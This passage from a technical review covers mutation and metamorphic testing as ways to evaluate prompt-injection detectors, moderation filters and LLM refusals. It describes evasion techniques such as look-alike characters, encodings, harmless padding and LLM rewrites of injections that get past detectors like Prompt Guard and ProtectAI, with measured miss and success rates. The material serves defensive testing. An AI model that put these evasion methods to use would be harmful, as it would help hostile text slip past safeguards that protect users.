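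High scores were still useful. The 10% of suites with the highest scores detected faults more often than random suites of the same size, by an average of 11 percentage points for the Java programs and 46 for the C programs. Those averages exclude the 40% of Java faults and 13% of C faults for which the difference was not statistically significant.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, reject comparing test suites of equal size. They argue that developers try to exercise the program's behavior, and that the suite's size follows from this rather than from a target number of tests. In their own comparison, choosing tests to kill mutants worked better than choosing the same number at random, especially once the tests already ran all the code they could. Four of the eight authors also worked on the 2014 study.

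The two sides disagree about how well the mutation score measures a test suite, but both find that surviving mutants help testers improve one. Google uses them only for that purpose. Its system shows developers surviving mutants during code review, at most seven per file, and doesn't compute a score. Petrović and colleagues found that the more often a file's surviving mutants had been reported, the fewer new mutants survived in it (a rank correlation of −0.50).

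### Why equivalence is undecidable

The mutant with a ≤ b is easy to recognize as equivalent, but the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output. Budd and colleagues show that this also limits automatic test generation. If a tool could always produce inputs that kill every mutant that isn't equivalent, running a mutant and the original on those inputs would show whether the two are equivalent, so the tool would solve an undecidable problem.

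They also show that a single small change can create this difficulty. If a rule applies whenever condition 1 holds, and a mutant requires condition 2 as well, the mutant is equivalent exactly when condition 1 always implies condition 2. The conditions can be about anything a program computes, so whether one implies the other can itself be undecidable.

Researchers handle equivalent mutants in different ways. Just and colleagues left them in, since they count equally against any two suites under comparison. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) gives a language model the original and mutated functions and asks it to write a test that tells them apart. It keeps a mutant only if one of a fixed number of attempts succeeds. This guarantees that no equivalent mutant remains, but it also discards any real fault that the model fails to expose, so the remaining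 faults are probably easier to detect than average.

Testers need a program mutant to behave differently from the original program, but they need a reworded injection to keep the meaning of the original attack. Unrecognized equivalent mutants make a test suite look worse than it is, and variants that are no longer attacks make a detector look worse than it is.

### Faults in neural networks

Changing lines of code reveals little about a neural network, because most of its behavior comes from training. Researchers therefore developed operators that damage the training data, the training program or the trained model. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) reports 13 such operators in DeepMutation (2018), which put faults into both the training data and the code, and five in MuNN, which alter the model. It also reports 24 in DeepCrime (2021), including changes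 to the training data, the activation functions, the loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) and the optimization method.

Killing a mutant is harder to define here than for ordinary programs. Training usually involves randomness, so two runs of the same correct code can produce models that give different outputs for some inputs. A single different output therefore doesn't prove that a test has detected the fault. Operators that change the data or the training program also require the tester to train a new model for each mutant, which takes a lot of compute for large models.

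Later researchers extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and to unsupervised learning, in which it learns from unlabelled data. Researchers also use the vocabulary of mutation for tests that leave the model unchanged. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) describes a study in which Delcourt and colleagues tested language models that review software design diagrams. The researchers put defects into the diagrams, called the altered diagrams mutants, and counted a mutant as killed if the model reported its defect. The models killed 82.4% of the mutants. Because the mutants are inputs, this percentage measures the models' performance, even though it resembles a classical mutation score.

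### Three ways to change an input

Delcourt and colleagues used 11 operators, five that follow fixed rules and six that use a language model to make the change. Testers of injection detectors can make variants in the same two ways, or they can use the detector's responses to guide the changes.

An operator fixed in advance, such as a misspelling rule or a change of format, works the same way on every seed. So the tester can give all detectors identical variants and attribute a changed verdict to a known change, and other people can repeat the test exactly. But the test covers only the changes its designers thought of, and developers who know the operators can train their detectors on them.

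A language model can write more varied and natural text. But a single paraphrase may change the vocabulary, sentence order and length all at once, so it is harder to tell why a defense missed it. The wording also depends on the model and can differ between runs, so the tester has to save the variants for others to repeat the test. Zheng and colleagues describe an intermediate approach in which the language model uses an existing test suite to write code that transforms inputs. Once written, the code can work like any other fixed operator.

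In a guided search, a tester or program tries a variant, observes the target's response and uses it to choose the next variant. Language models can do every step, from writing and running tests to checking and refining them. A guided search can find weaknesses that fixed test sets miss, but its result depends on the number of attempts, and it tests each detector on different texts.

### What each practice shows about a defense

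Mutation can mean changing the attacks, to test whether a defense still works when an attacker words things differently, or changing the defense, to test whether an existing set of attacks would reveal a fault such as a blocking step that no longer runs. If thousands of attack variants all trigger the same rule, a detector can do well on them even though its other rules have stopped working.

The two methods can also be combined. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) uses program mutants to grade fuzzers, the tools that generate changed inputs.

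Tests that use changed inputs can miss flaws in security tools. Hill recounts a study of nine tools that search programs for misuse of encryption. The researchers planted 20,303 variants of known mistakes in real software and found 19 previously undocumented flaws in the tools. They also found that one tool, CryptoGuard, had analyzed only 871 of 2,515 mutants in Android apps, because it couldn't handle apps whose code was split across several files. It reported no problems in the code it hadn't analyzed, and the researchers said that their mutation tests had not detected this gap.

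Hill changed the checker itself, a program that verifies evidence files behind published test results. Hill disabled each of the 112 places where the program could reject a file, one at a time, and ran all the tests after each change. The tests detected only 37 of the 112 changes, a score of 0.33. A collection of 16 falsified files, made specifically to prove that the program could reject bad evidence, detected 10 of the changes.

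Hill then fixed four known defects and added tests for them, but the tests still caught only 37 of the original 112 changes. Writing tests for each surviving rejection point raised the score to 112 of 119 on the slightly larger program. That increase was partly guaranteed because Hill wrote the new tests to catch exactly these changes. The study also covers only one program, which Hill wrote, so its percentages are weak evidence about other checkers. It does show that every test can still pass when a check is missing, as initially happened for 75 of the 112 rejection points when each was disabled on its own.

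Hill's program does not involve prompt injection. A single search of arXiv found no study that grades a set of injection tests by adding faults to the defense. Researchers do remove layers of an injection defense one at a time, but to measure how much protection each adds, not to grade the tests.

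## Metamorphic testing of machine-learning systems

Most of the evidence on metamorphic testing of trained models comes from outside prompt injection. The systems most similar to injection detectors are content filters on social platforms, which also have to recognize hostile text whose authors want it to get through. Researchers have run metamorphic tests on several commercial filters and, more recently, on general-purpose language models.

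### From classifiers to language

Trained models also have an oracle problem, because nobody writes down the right output for every new input. In 2011, Xie and colleagues addressed this for two simple classifiers: k-nearest neighbors, which labels an item by its most similar training examples, and naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each of the item's features. They defined eleven relations, one of which is that reordering the features in the same way throughout the training data and the test item should not change the predicted class. The method exposed real faults in Weka, a popular open-source machine-learning package.

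Those relations mainly tested whether programmers had implemented a learning algorithm correctly. DeepTest (2018) tested what neural networks for self-driving cars had learned. Its relation requires the steering angle to stay nearly the same when the tester adds rain, fog or blur to a camera image. DeepTest found thousands of violations in three networks from a public competition.

CheckList (2020) applied similar tests to language software. For example, replacing one place name with another in a customer's comment should not change the sentiment a model assigns to it. In a user study, practitioners using CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those working without it. The models tested in all three studies are long out of date, but later work still uses the same kinds of metamorphic relation.

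### How real users disguise toxic messages

Moderation filters look for toxic posts, a label that covers abuse, malicious advertising and pornography. Many commercial filters combine a neural network with rules, such as a list of banned words. *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) bases its tests of such filters on what real users do to get past them.

Three annotators judged whether each of 2,000 messages was toxic and whether its author had altered it to evade a filter. The messages were drawn at random from four public collections of tweets, text messages, shopping comments and forum posts, some in English and some in Chinese. By majority vote, 1,476 were toxic, and 121 of those (8%) had been deliberately altered.

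The researchers sorted the alterations into eleven kinds and turned each into an invariance relation. Six change characters, for instance by substituting look-alikes. Four change words, and one surrounds the message with harmless sentences. Replacing a word with one that sounds like it was the most common alteration, at 36.4% of the altered messages. Some of the other relations are based on far fewer messages, with three (2.5%) for adding harmless sentences and one for merging neighboring letters into a single look-alike.

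The tool makes variants by altering 20 words per dataset that are frequent in toxic messages but rare elsewhere. Two annotators rated 1,100 variants from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.51 for toxicity and 4.12 for realism. The averages don't show how many variants had stopped being toxic.

### Error rates of commercial filters

Wang and colleagues tested Google Jigsaw's Perspective, the moderation services of Baidu and Huawei, and two academic models based on the language model BERT. For each filter, they kept only the seeds it already caught. The error-finding rate is the share of those seeds' variants that the filter passes, which corresponds to the 20 losses among 70 caught seeds in the earlier example. The rate therefore excludes seeds that the filter missed from the start. Huawei's filter, for instance, flagged only 598 of 1,515 unmodified messages from the abuse data.

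The highest rates were 83.9% for Google, 82.5% for Huawei and 51% for Baidu (52.2% in the detailed results). One academic model reached 91.2%. Each figure is for the most damaging kind of change on one kind of content. Averaged over all the changes that fooled at least one filter, the rates on the same content were about 56% for Google, 49% for Huawei and 35% for Baidu.

The table shows error-finding rates on abusive messages for seven classes of change.

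| Change | Google | Baidu | Huawei | Academic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 19.4% | 28.0% | 75.9% | 91.2% |
| Added special characters | 57.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 88.9% |
| Added ordinary characters | 72.7% | 12.1% | 56.2% | 88.9% |
| Sound-alike words | 73.4% | 26.8% | 77.4% | 85.6% |
| Abbreviations | 83.9% | 22.7% | 63.4% | 88.9% |
| Split words | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.6% |
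| Harmless surroundings | 41.7% | 24.7% | 0.0% | 4.6% |

The columns don't support a reliable ranking of the products, because Google's filter was tested on English messages and the other two on Chinese ones, and each filter had its own seeds. Differences within a column are more informative. Special characters hardly affected Huawei's filter, but more than half of the variants with ordinary characters got past it. Wang and colleagues suggest that commercial filters remove unusual characters before classifying a message, a step that Baidu describes in a patent. Testing with a fixed list of toxic messages would not have distinguished the effect of this cleaning step from that of the classifier.

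The error-finding rate also depends on how heavily the tester alters the seeds. The rates were higher when the tool altered all the chosen words in a message than when it altered half of them, and they rose as the tool had more words to choose from, up to about 40. Testers therefore have to report the amount of change as well as the kind.

### Retraining on the variants

Developers can retrain a filter on variants that fool it. Wang and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on English tweets, collected 300 variants that got past it, added them to the training data, and retrained it. Error-finding rates for individual kinds of change ranged from 12.0% to 76.2% before retraining, and the highest afterwards was 5.9%. Accuracy on the original test set fell only slightly, from 91.5% to 91.2%.

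The second round of tests used the same kinds of change as the new training examples, so this result doesn't show how the classifier would handle a kind it had not seen. The original test set also can't show whether the classifier had begun to flag harmless messages that contain abbreviations or a second language, as Akhi's classifier did with harmless encoded texts.

### Toxic images and audio

A user can also post toxic text as a picture. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examined 5,000 images from social platforms, found 240 toxic ones with deliberate alterations, and derived 21 relations from them. It tested five commercial products, from Google, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The products caught an average of 97.8% of 150 toxic images taken from the internet. Yet for each product, at least one kind of alteration evaded detection every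 time.

The alterations that exposed errors most often were not the most common. Scribbles over the text made up 46.3% of the real alterations and had error-finding rates between 4% and 68% on the commercial products. Mirror images had rates between 86% and 100% but made up only 7.5% of the real alterations. People also struggle to read mirrored text until they flip it back. A rate of 100% is therefore a poor measure of how often these products fail on the alterations that users actually make.

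*Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) followed the same plan for audio. The researchers collected 2,000 altered clips from YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok, and 1,603 passed the annotators' checks. Of the 14 relations they derived, five change a basic property of the sound, such as speed or pitch; seven combine such changes into effects like echo; and two change how the speaker pronounces or paces the words. The researchers used text-to-speech software to turn written toxic messages into seeds.

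The abstract lists error-finding rates of "up to" 38.6% for Gladia, 18.3% for Assembly AI, 35.1% for Baidu, 16.7% for Nextdata and 51.1% for Tencent. The results section presents the same figures as averages, which fits the detailed data better because some individual relations reached 100% on Baidu's and Tencent's products. Tencent's 51.1% is therefore comparable to the 56% average for Google's text filter, rather than its maximum of 83.9%. The comparison is still rough because the two studies tested different products, with different content and different changes to that content.

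Retraining helped here as well, though less uniformly. After the researchers fine-tuned an academic voice classifier on variants, most of its error rates on toxic clips fell to 15% or less, but one stayed at 40%. Unlike the text study, this one also reports false alarms on harmless clips with the same alterations. Averaged over the twelve kinds of change, they rose from about 1.4% to 3.3%. The increase is modest, but testing only toxic seeds would have missed it.

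Wang and colleagues also compared their variants with attacks that adapt to the model. On the English academic model, the variants succeeded 57.2% of the time. An attack that used the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input affect the output, succeeded 90.5% of the time, while two attacks without access to gradients succeeded 35.0% and 10.5% of the time. Fixed variants can therefore be a harder test than some adaptive attacks but still understate the risk from an attacker who has a copy of the model.

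### Violations by language models

Language models can return any text, so their outputs are harder to compare than the labels that moderation filters return. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) examine how well the method works under those conditions. They searched 1,024 papers for relations that apply to language software and kept 44, the earliest from 2018. These papers yielded 191 relations for 24 tasks, which include content moderation but not injection detection.

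Their tool, LLMorph, implements 36 of the relations. It uses ordinary code to make the variants for 15 of them, and for the other 21 it prompts a language model, Hermes 2, to rewrite the seed. The researchers ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 itself. The models answered questions about a passage, judged whether one sentence follows from another, rated sentiment, and named the relation between two things in a text. All three models are now old, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current models.

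On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation. Violation rates ranged from 0% to 80% across relations, but only from 14% (GPT-4) to 21% (Hermes 2) across models. The choice of relations can thus affect a violation rate more than the choice of model.

The seeds came from labelled datasets, so Cho and colleagues could also compare the violations with the correct answers:

| Answer to the seed | Relation holds | Relation violated |
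|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 53% | about 11% |
| Wrong | about 27% | about 10% |

The models answered about 37% of the seeds wrongly, and the relations exposed only about a quarter of those errors. For the other errors, the answers to the seed and the variant agreed closely enough to satisfy the relation. The relations also caught the 11% of cases in the top right cell, which a test that used only the labelled seeds would have recorded as passes.

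### How many violations were real

METAL, an earlier framework, applied 13 relations to language models, but its developers did not check how many of the violations were genuine. Cho and colleagues randomly selected three violations from each combination of model, task and relation and inspected them by hand. They judged 62% to be real faults, a figure Terragni also cites. Cho and colleagues give the sample size as 967 in one place and 937 in another. The sample weighted rare and frequent violations equally, so 62% is not an estimate of the share of real faults among all violations.

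The most common cause of a false alarm was a faulty variant. Some misspellings, for instance, garbled a word so badly that the question no longer made sense. Other false alarms arose when the tool compared two answers using a similarity score. It sometimes treated two ways of saying "unknown" as different answers, or two correct descriptions of a relationship as contradictory. When the models had to choose among three fixed answers, the comparison caused no false alarms.

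*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) reports that the share of false alarms ranges from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. A tester who pools all relations into one violation rate could therefore be combining violations that are nearly all real with violations that are mostly false alarms.

Chance also affected the results. Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 initially failing tests nine times, with the same seeds and variants. Only 28% failed all ten runs, while 62% failed at least six. However, repetition does not filter out faulty variants. Among the false alarms caused by a faulty variant, 46% failed all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults.

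### Automatic checks on the variants

Two studies from 2026 try to remove faulty variants before they affect the results. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* examines refusals of harmful requests. It collected 56 safety claims from the documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then took 97 harmful requests from a public benchmark as seeds. Both models refused more than 95% of these requests.

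Seven mutation operators produced the variants. They replace words with near-synonyms, insert or delete a modifier, switch the request from first to third person or back, paraphrase it, or change the social group it mentions. The tool can apply several operators in a row. Four automatic checks then reject variants that are ungrammatical, read unnaturally, change the meaning too much or stay too close to the original wording. The meaning check doesn't apply to changes of social group, which alter the meaning on purpose. After a stricter selection, 1,836 variants remained.

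Three automatic judges decided by majority vote whether each model had complied. Of the 3,417 tests in which the model refused the seed, they flagged 312 (about 9%) in which it complied with the variant. Three people then reviewed all 312 cases and confirmed 19, or 0.6% of the 3,417 tests. In 159 of the 312 cases, the variant had lost its harmful intent. In many others, the model had not really complied.

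The automatic checks worked for most variants. In a separate sample of 150 variants, 89.3% kept the harmful intent of the seed, but only 28.2% of the 312 apparent failures did. A model should answer a request that is no longer harmful, so faulty variants are overrepresented among the apparent failures. A high rate of valid variants overall therefore doesn't show that most apparent failures are real.

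Even so, the 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of the nine safety claims that the seeds could test through refusals. They came from 11 of the 167 combinations of model and seed, so 6.6% of combinations had at least one confirmed failure, about ten times the rate per variant. The true number of failures may be higher, because people reviewed only the cases that the automatic judges had flagged.

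In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) looked for a better way to choose what to change in a text. They tested four small models, each trained to classify film reviews, news stories or software problem reports. An explanation method first estimates which words most influenced the model's decision. The best method, occlusion, hides each word in turn and measures how much the model's score changes. A language model then rewrites the text to weaken an influential word or add a distracting one. Two filters check that the original and the rewrite imply each other and that the rewrite reads naturally.

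The study compared 20 configurations, combining four ways to choose words (one of them random) with five ways to change the text. The filters had a large effect. When the tool deleted the most influential word from film reviews, one model changed its verdict on 17.6% of the variants, but only 1.7% of the variants both changed the verdict and passed the filters.

Chen and Besenk report that their approach found 2.30 times as many verified failures as rule-based changes. Most of that gain seems to come from the rewriting, not the explanations. Rule-based changes produced verified failures in about 1.6% of cases on average. Rewrites that weakened a word did so in 4.63% of cases when the word was chosen by occlusion and in 3.91% when it was chosen at random. For rewrites that added a word, the figures were 2.76% and 2.67%, a difference that could easily be noise.

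Human reviewers checked 383 of the variants and judged that 94.7% of those accepted by the meaning filter had kept their label. The two filters together accepted 31.4% of the rule-based variants with randomly inserted words, but the reviewers found only 8.6% both natural and correctly labelled. Rewrites took 4.7 seconds per variant to produce, compared with 0.2 seconds for rule-based changes.

### What carries over to injection detectors

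Outputs are much easier to compare when a detector only flags or passes a text, because two verdicts either match or they don't, as with the three fixed answers in the study of language models. Testers can also follow the pilot studies' example by deriving operators from altered injections that attackers have sent. They can then weight the results by how often each alteration occurs, so that a rare but damaging one does not dominate the score.

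The check on whether a variant is still harmful is harder to transfer to prompt injection. A toxic message does its harm when people read it, so annotators who recognize an altered insult have good evidence that it is still toxic. An injection has to work on a language model, which may ignore a badly misspelled instruction that people easily understand, or decode and obey encoded text that looks like gibberish to them. A rating of 4.51 out of 5 from human readers would therefore not show whether either kind of variant still works.

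Context also matters more for an injection than for a toxic message. An insult is usually an insult wherever it appears, but a request for a summary in rhyme is an ordinary instruction when it comes from the user and an injection when it appears in a supplier's email. Surrounding a toxic message with harmless sentences leaves the insult intact, but doing the same to an injection could affect whether the model follows it. The tester therefore needs to record where the application reads the text and which model receives it.

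Testers also need to check that each seed injection works on the target model before testing its variants, a step that moderation studies could skip. In Biswas's experiment, fewer than half of the 210 injections worked on either model. Without this check, a tester can't tell whether a variant failed because of the rewording or because the seed never worked on that model.

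## When a changed attack is still the same attack

The argument for varied tests depends on the variants still being attacks. Like an equivalent program mutant, a variant that is no longer an attack distorts the score unless the tester removes it. To find such variants, the tester has to decide what counts as the same attack. A change to a text can preserve its meaning, its author's intent, or its effect on the model that reads it, but preserving one doesn't always preserve the others.

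### Meaning, intent and effect

The planted line in the supplier's email is a request for the assistant to write its summary in rhyme. The table shows four changes a tester could make to that line.

| Change | Same meaning? | Same intent? | Same effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful paraphrase that the model ignores | yes | yes | no |
| Encoded version | yes, once decoded | yes | only on models that can decode it |
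| Rewrite that only mentions rhyming summaries | no | no | no |
| Same line, typed by the user | yes | no | yes |

An encoded version of an attack is still an attack only on systems that can decode it. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Devil is in the Context* that an agent may understand languages or encodings that a detector doesn't. A human reviewer may not understand them either, so the researchers judge an instruction's readability relative to a reviewer with a stated background.

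The rewrite that only mentions rhyming summaries can share almost every word with the original, but it no longer contains an instruction, so a detector should not flag it.

In the last row, the words stay the same but are no longer an attack. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document with a sentence telling the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, that sentence is part of the material to summarize, and an agent that sends the report has followed an injection. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence is a legitimate command. The sender matters too, because a request for confidential details may be routine from a colleague but an attack from a stranger.

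Chang and colleagues classify each injection together with the user's task and the system around it, including its tools, its memory and the sources it trusts. Their labels record what the attacker wants to happen, whether or not the agent complies, so a faithful paraphrase that fails is still an injection. An operator who wants to know how many attacks would do damage needs to look at the effect instead. Most testers use automated checks that measure meaning, or something close to it, and assume that an attack that keeps its meaning also keeps its intent and effect.

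### How often generated tests go wrong

Edits used to test ordinary language software often fail to preserve even the meaning of the text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that replace words with synonyms until a classifier labels the text differently. The developers of both programs intended them to preserve each text's meaning and grammar.

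Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that an altered text kept the original meaning, and proposed 4 ("agree") as the minimum score. Texts altered by the TextFooler attack averaged 3.28, and those altered by GeneticAttack averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. In one film review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling", and the classifier's output changed from positive to negative. This counted as a successful attack, although the new label was arguably correct.

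"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" tightened TextFooler's checks until people agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. The attack's success rate on five datasets fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%. Some of the lost successes were probably valid, since stricter checks also reject good variants. Even so, if changing the checks can move a robustness figure by more than 70 points, the figure depends on the checks as much as on the classifier.

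Loose checks can also distort comparisons between methods of making variants. TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's. When Morris and colleagues applied the same checks to both methods on film reviews, GeneticAttack had the slightly higher success rate, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose checks and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. TextFooler's apparent advantage came from accepting worse variants. The success rates of two sets of injection variants could differ for the same reason.

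*AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) measured how many reported software errors are actually errors in the tests. It used four published techniques to make 8,000 test cases for software that rates sentiment, decides whether one sentence follows from another, or decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The software failed 3,262 of them, and three people reviewed each of 500 randomly chosen failures. In 44% of these, the edit had changed the correct answer, so the failure was a false alarm. The meaning had changed in 71%, and 57% read unnaturally. Only 15% kept their meaning and read naturally.

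At least 27% of the failures therefore had a new meaning but the same correct answer. Huang and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who enjoyed a film at home in one version and at the cinema in the other. The change doesn't affect the correct sentiment rating, but it would affect the correct answer if the software had to determine whether the reviewer went out. Similarly, a tester could change the delivery date in the supplier's email without affecting the injection, but changing one word in the planted line might mean it is no longer an injection.

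Both studies tested older techniques, which mostly replace single words. Language models now write better variants, and nearly all of those that passed the meaning filter in Chen and Besenk's experiment had kept their label. But Huang and colleagues sampled only failures, where bad variants are more concentrated. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* reports the same pattern with much newer models. Variants that had lost their harmful intent were far more common among apparent failures than in a general sample.

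### What each check can establish

The most common automatic check converts the seed and the variant into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and rejects the variant if the two lists are not similar enough. High similarity is reasonable evidence that two texts are about the same thing, but only weak evidence that they have the same meaning. Huang and colleagues found that the embeddings of "accept" and "reject" from one widely used language model had a similarity of 0.846, where identical embeddings score 1.

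Long texts make this worse, because one changed word hardly moves the average. An indirect injection is often a single line in a long document, so a check that compares whole documents could accept a variant in which the planted line no longer contains an instruction. AEON, a tool by Huang and colleagues, compares the few words around each change as well as the full texts. Filtering with AEON reduced false alarms from 44% to 26.2% of the reported errors.

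The right threshold also depends on the task. Huang and colleagues chose 0.87 for sentiment and 0.91 for matching questions, so anyone testing injections would have to set a new threshold using injections. Even a threshold that seems strict may let through attacks that have lost their harmful intent. *Specification-Based Testing* required a similarity of at least 0.85 for six of its seven operators. The exempt operator, which changes the social group in a request, produced 100 of the 312 apparent failures. People judged that 159 of the 312 had lost their harmful intent. At most 100 of those 159 could have come from the exempt operator, so at least 59 had passed the similarity check.

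Other filters test whether a variant reads naturally, either by checking for grammatical errors or by measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. Neither method can show that a variant is still an attack, because a fluent, harmless sentence passes both. In the experiment by Morris and colleagues, removing the grammar check raised the success rate by less than two points on every dataset, while removing the check on word similarity raised it by 42 to 73 points.

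Naturalness filters may even remove variants that belong in the test. Huang and colleagues discard unnatural texts because such texts rarely occur in practice, which makes sense for film reviews. But attackers misspell and encode text on purpose, so testers should check whether the target model can still read a strange-looking injection rather than discard it for its appearance.

People can judge meaning and, if they know the context, intent, but their answers depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues warn against asking how "similar" two texts are, because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning. They recommend asking whether the change preserved the meaning. Reviewers judging an injection also need the whole document and the user's task, since the planted line alone doesn't show whether it is an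 attack.

Careful reviewers still disagree about whether a variant has kept its harmful intent. In *Specification-Based Testing*, three researchers judged this question, and their agreement was 0.627 on a general sample and 0.557 on the apparent failures, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They marked 47 of the 312 apparent failures as unclear on this question and could not agree on another 18, so about a fifth remained undecided.

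Only a trial on a live model can show whether a variant still works. If the model follows the planted line, and wouldn't have done the same thing anyway, the variant is still an attack on that model. A failed trial could mean that the variant has become harmless or that the model resisted a genuine attack, so it isn't enough to reject the variant. Chang and colleagues also describe injections that take effect only under a condition, such as a particular request later in the conversation, and injections split across separate documents. A trial with one document and one request would record both kinds as failures.

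### Detectors and live models on the same attacks

Biswas's study ran the same indirect injections through the detectors and through live models, so the injections that detectors flag can be compared with those that work. Biswas set the detection thresholds using one public dataset of standalone prompts and then kept them fixed for five sets of texts. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed and, in the last row, its false-alarm rate on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks.

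| Test set | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 standalone injections | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| 396 jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| 60 indirect injections with harmful content | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| 150 indirect injections that change the task | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| 339 harmless prompts (flagged) | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

The indirect injections with harmful content add scams or misinformation to the output. The others make the model do things like translate, reverse or encode its answer, but the instructions themselves are in plain language.

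Biswas reset each detector's threshold on the harmless documents from the indirect tests, again allowing a 1% false alarm rate. The detectors still missed between 68% and 100% of the indirect injections.

Biswas's main finding is that the detectors gave missed attacks scores very close to zero. This is partly because the thresholds were low, between 0.004 and 0.028, and an attack is missed only if it scores below the threshold. But the missed attacks averaged even lower, between about 0.001 and 0.007. A tester therefore can't treat a very low score as a sign that a variant has become harmless.

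### Why the instruction needs its document

Biswas first scored the injected instructions on their own and discarded the results. Any user might type a bare request for a translation. The request becomes an indirect injection only inside a document that the user gave the model for another purpose, so a detector is right to pass it on its own. In the final version, Biswas added each instruction to the end of an email or a table.

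Biswas then made two more corrections. A detector Biswas had trained on standalone prompts flagged nearly every document, harmless or not, because documents were unlike its training data, so Biswas replaced it with released detectors. Biswas also removed instructions such as "recommend a book" from the source dataset, reasoning that a detector is arguably right to pass them.

That last decision is debatable. If the user asked for a summary of an email, a planted request for a book recommendation redirects the model just as the request for rhyme does, and the definition used by Chang and colleagues would include it. Biswas also gives translating a response as an example of a harmless instruction, but kept the translation category among the attacks. ProtectAI's classifier and the larger Prompt Guard classifier missed attacks in that category most often, with 27 and 25 misses out of 30, so the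 choice of what to count as an attack directly affects the miss rate.

The test documents were also short. Biswas gives a median length of 19 tokens, or roughly 15 words, for the indirect inputs, so the results may not hold for ordinary emails and reports.

### Labelled attacks that don't work

Biswas asked two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, to summarise each document that contained an injection. The attack success rates were 41% and 43%, so most of the labelled attacks failed even without a detector. Success depended heavily on what the injection requested. One category of request worked on every attempt, while two others worked only once in 13 attempts in a smaller sample.

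Attacks that the detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught. On the larger model, 38% of the attacks that ProtectAI's classifier missed succeeded, compared with 46% of those it caught. For the larger Prompt Guard classifier, the rates were 44% for missed attacks and 37% for caught ones. On the smaller model, both rates were 43% for ProtectAI's classifier, while the larger Prompt Guard classifier's were 41% for missed attacks and 45% for caught ones. The margins of error overlap in every case, but they are wide enough to hide a difference of several points. The smaller Prompt Guard classifier caught only 11 of the 210 attacks, too few for a useful comparison.

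Therefore, neither a detector's verdict nor the label a variant inherited from its seed shows whether the variant still works. The tester has to run both the seed and the variant on the target model. Current models may resist many more of these injections than the two in this experiment did, so the success rates don't carry over to other systems.

### Wording and structure

Biswas also tested whether detectors respond to the wording of an instruction or to its place inside a document. The experiment used openly harmful instructions and harmless-sounding ones that change the model's task. Biswas presented each kind alone and inside a fixed set of documents, then averaged the detectors' scores:

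| Detector | Harmless-sounding, alone | Harmless-sounding, in a document | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

A harmless-sounding request becomes an injection when it is placed in a document, even though its wording stays the same. A good detector should therefore give it a higher score. ProtectAI's average score instead fell to about a seventh of its original value, and both Prompt Guard classifiers scored the injection close to zero.

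The extra length did not cause the fall in ProtectAI's score. When Biswas surrounded the same instructions with 600 characters of text, the average score was 0.007 if the text was a coherent document and 0.600 if it was neutral padding.

Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than to the structure of an injection. The scores of the larger Prompt Guard classifier fit that explanation, since it scored harmful instructions higher in both settings, but ProtectAI's classifier gave harmless-sounding instructions more than twice the score of harmful ones when each stood alone. The averages also don't show how many attacks the detectors missed, since ProtectAI's average of 0.070 is above its blocking threshold of 0.028. Biswas calls the experiment exploratory because the idea for it came after the main results.

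The document around an injection is part of the test input. If a variant changes both the injected line and the document, either change could have caused a different verdict.

### What rewriting costs an attack

Rewriting an attack to avoid detection can remove much of its effect. Biswas had a language model reword 91 of the indirect injections for this purpose and told it to keep the request the same. The larger Prompt Guard classifier missed 54 of the originals and 90 of the rewrites. ProtectAI's classifier missed 59 of the originals and 79 of the rewrites.

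On the smaller target model, however, 35 of the 91 originals worked, compared with 14 of the rewrites chosen to get past Prompt Guard and 18 of those chosen to get past ProtectAI. A tester who treated every miss as a successful attack would count 90 successful attacks that got past Prompt Guard, although only 14 of those rewrites worked.

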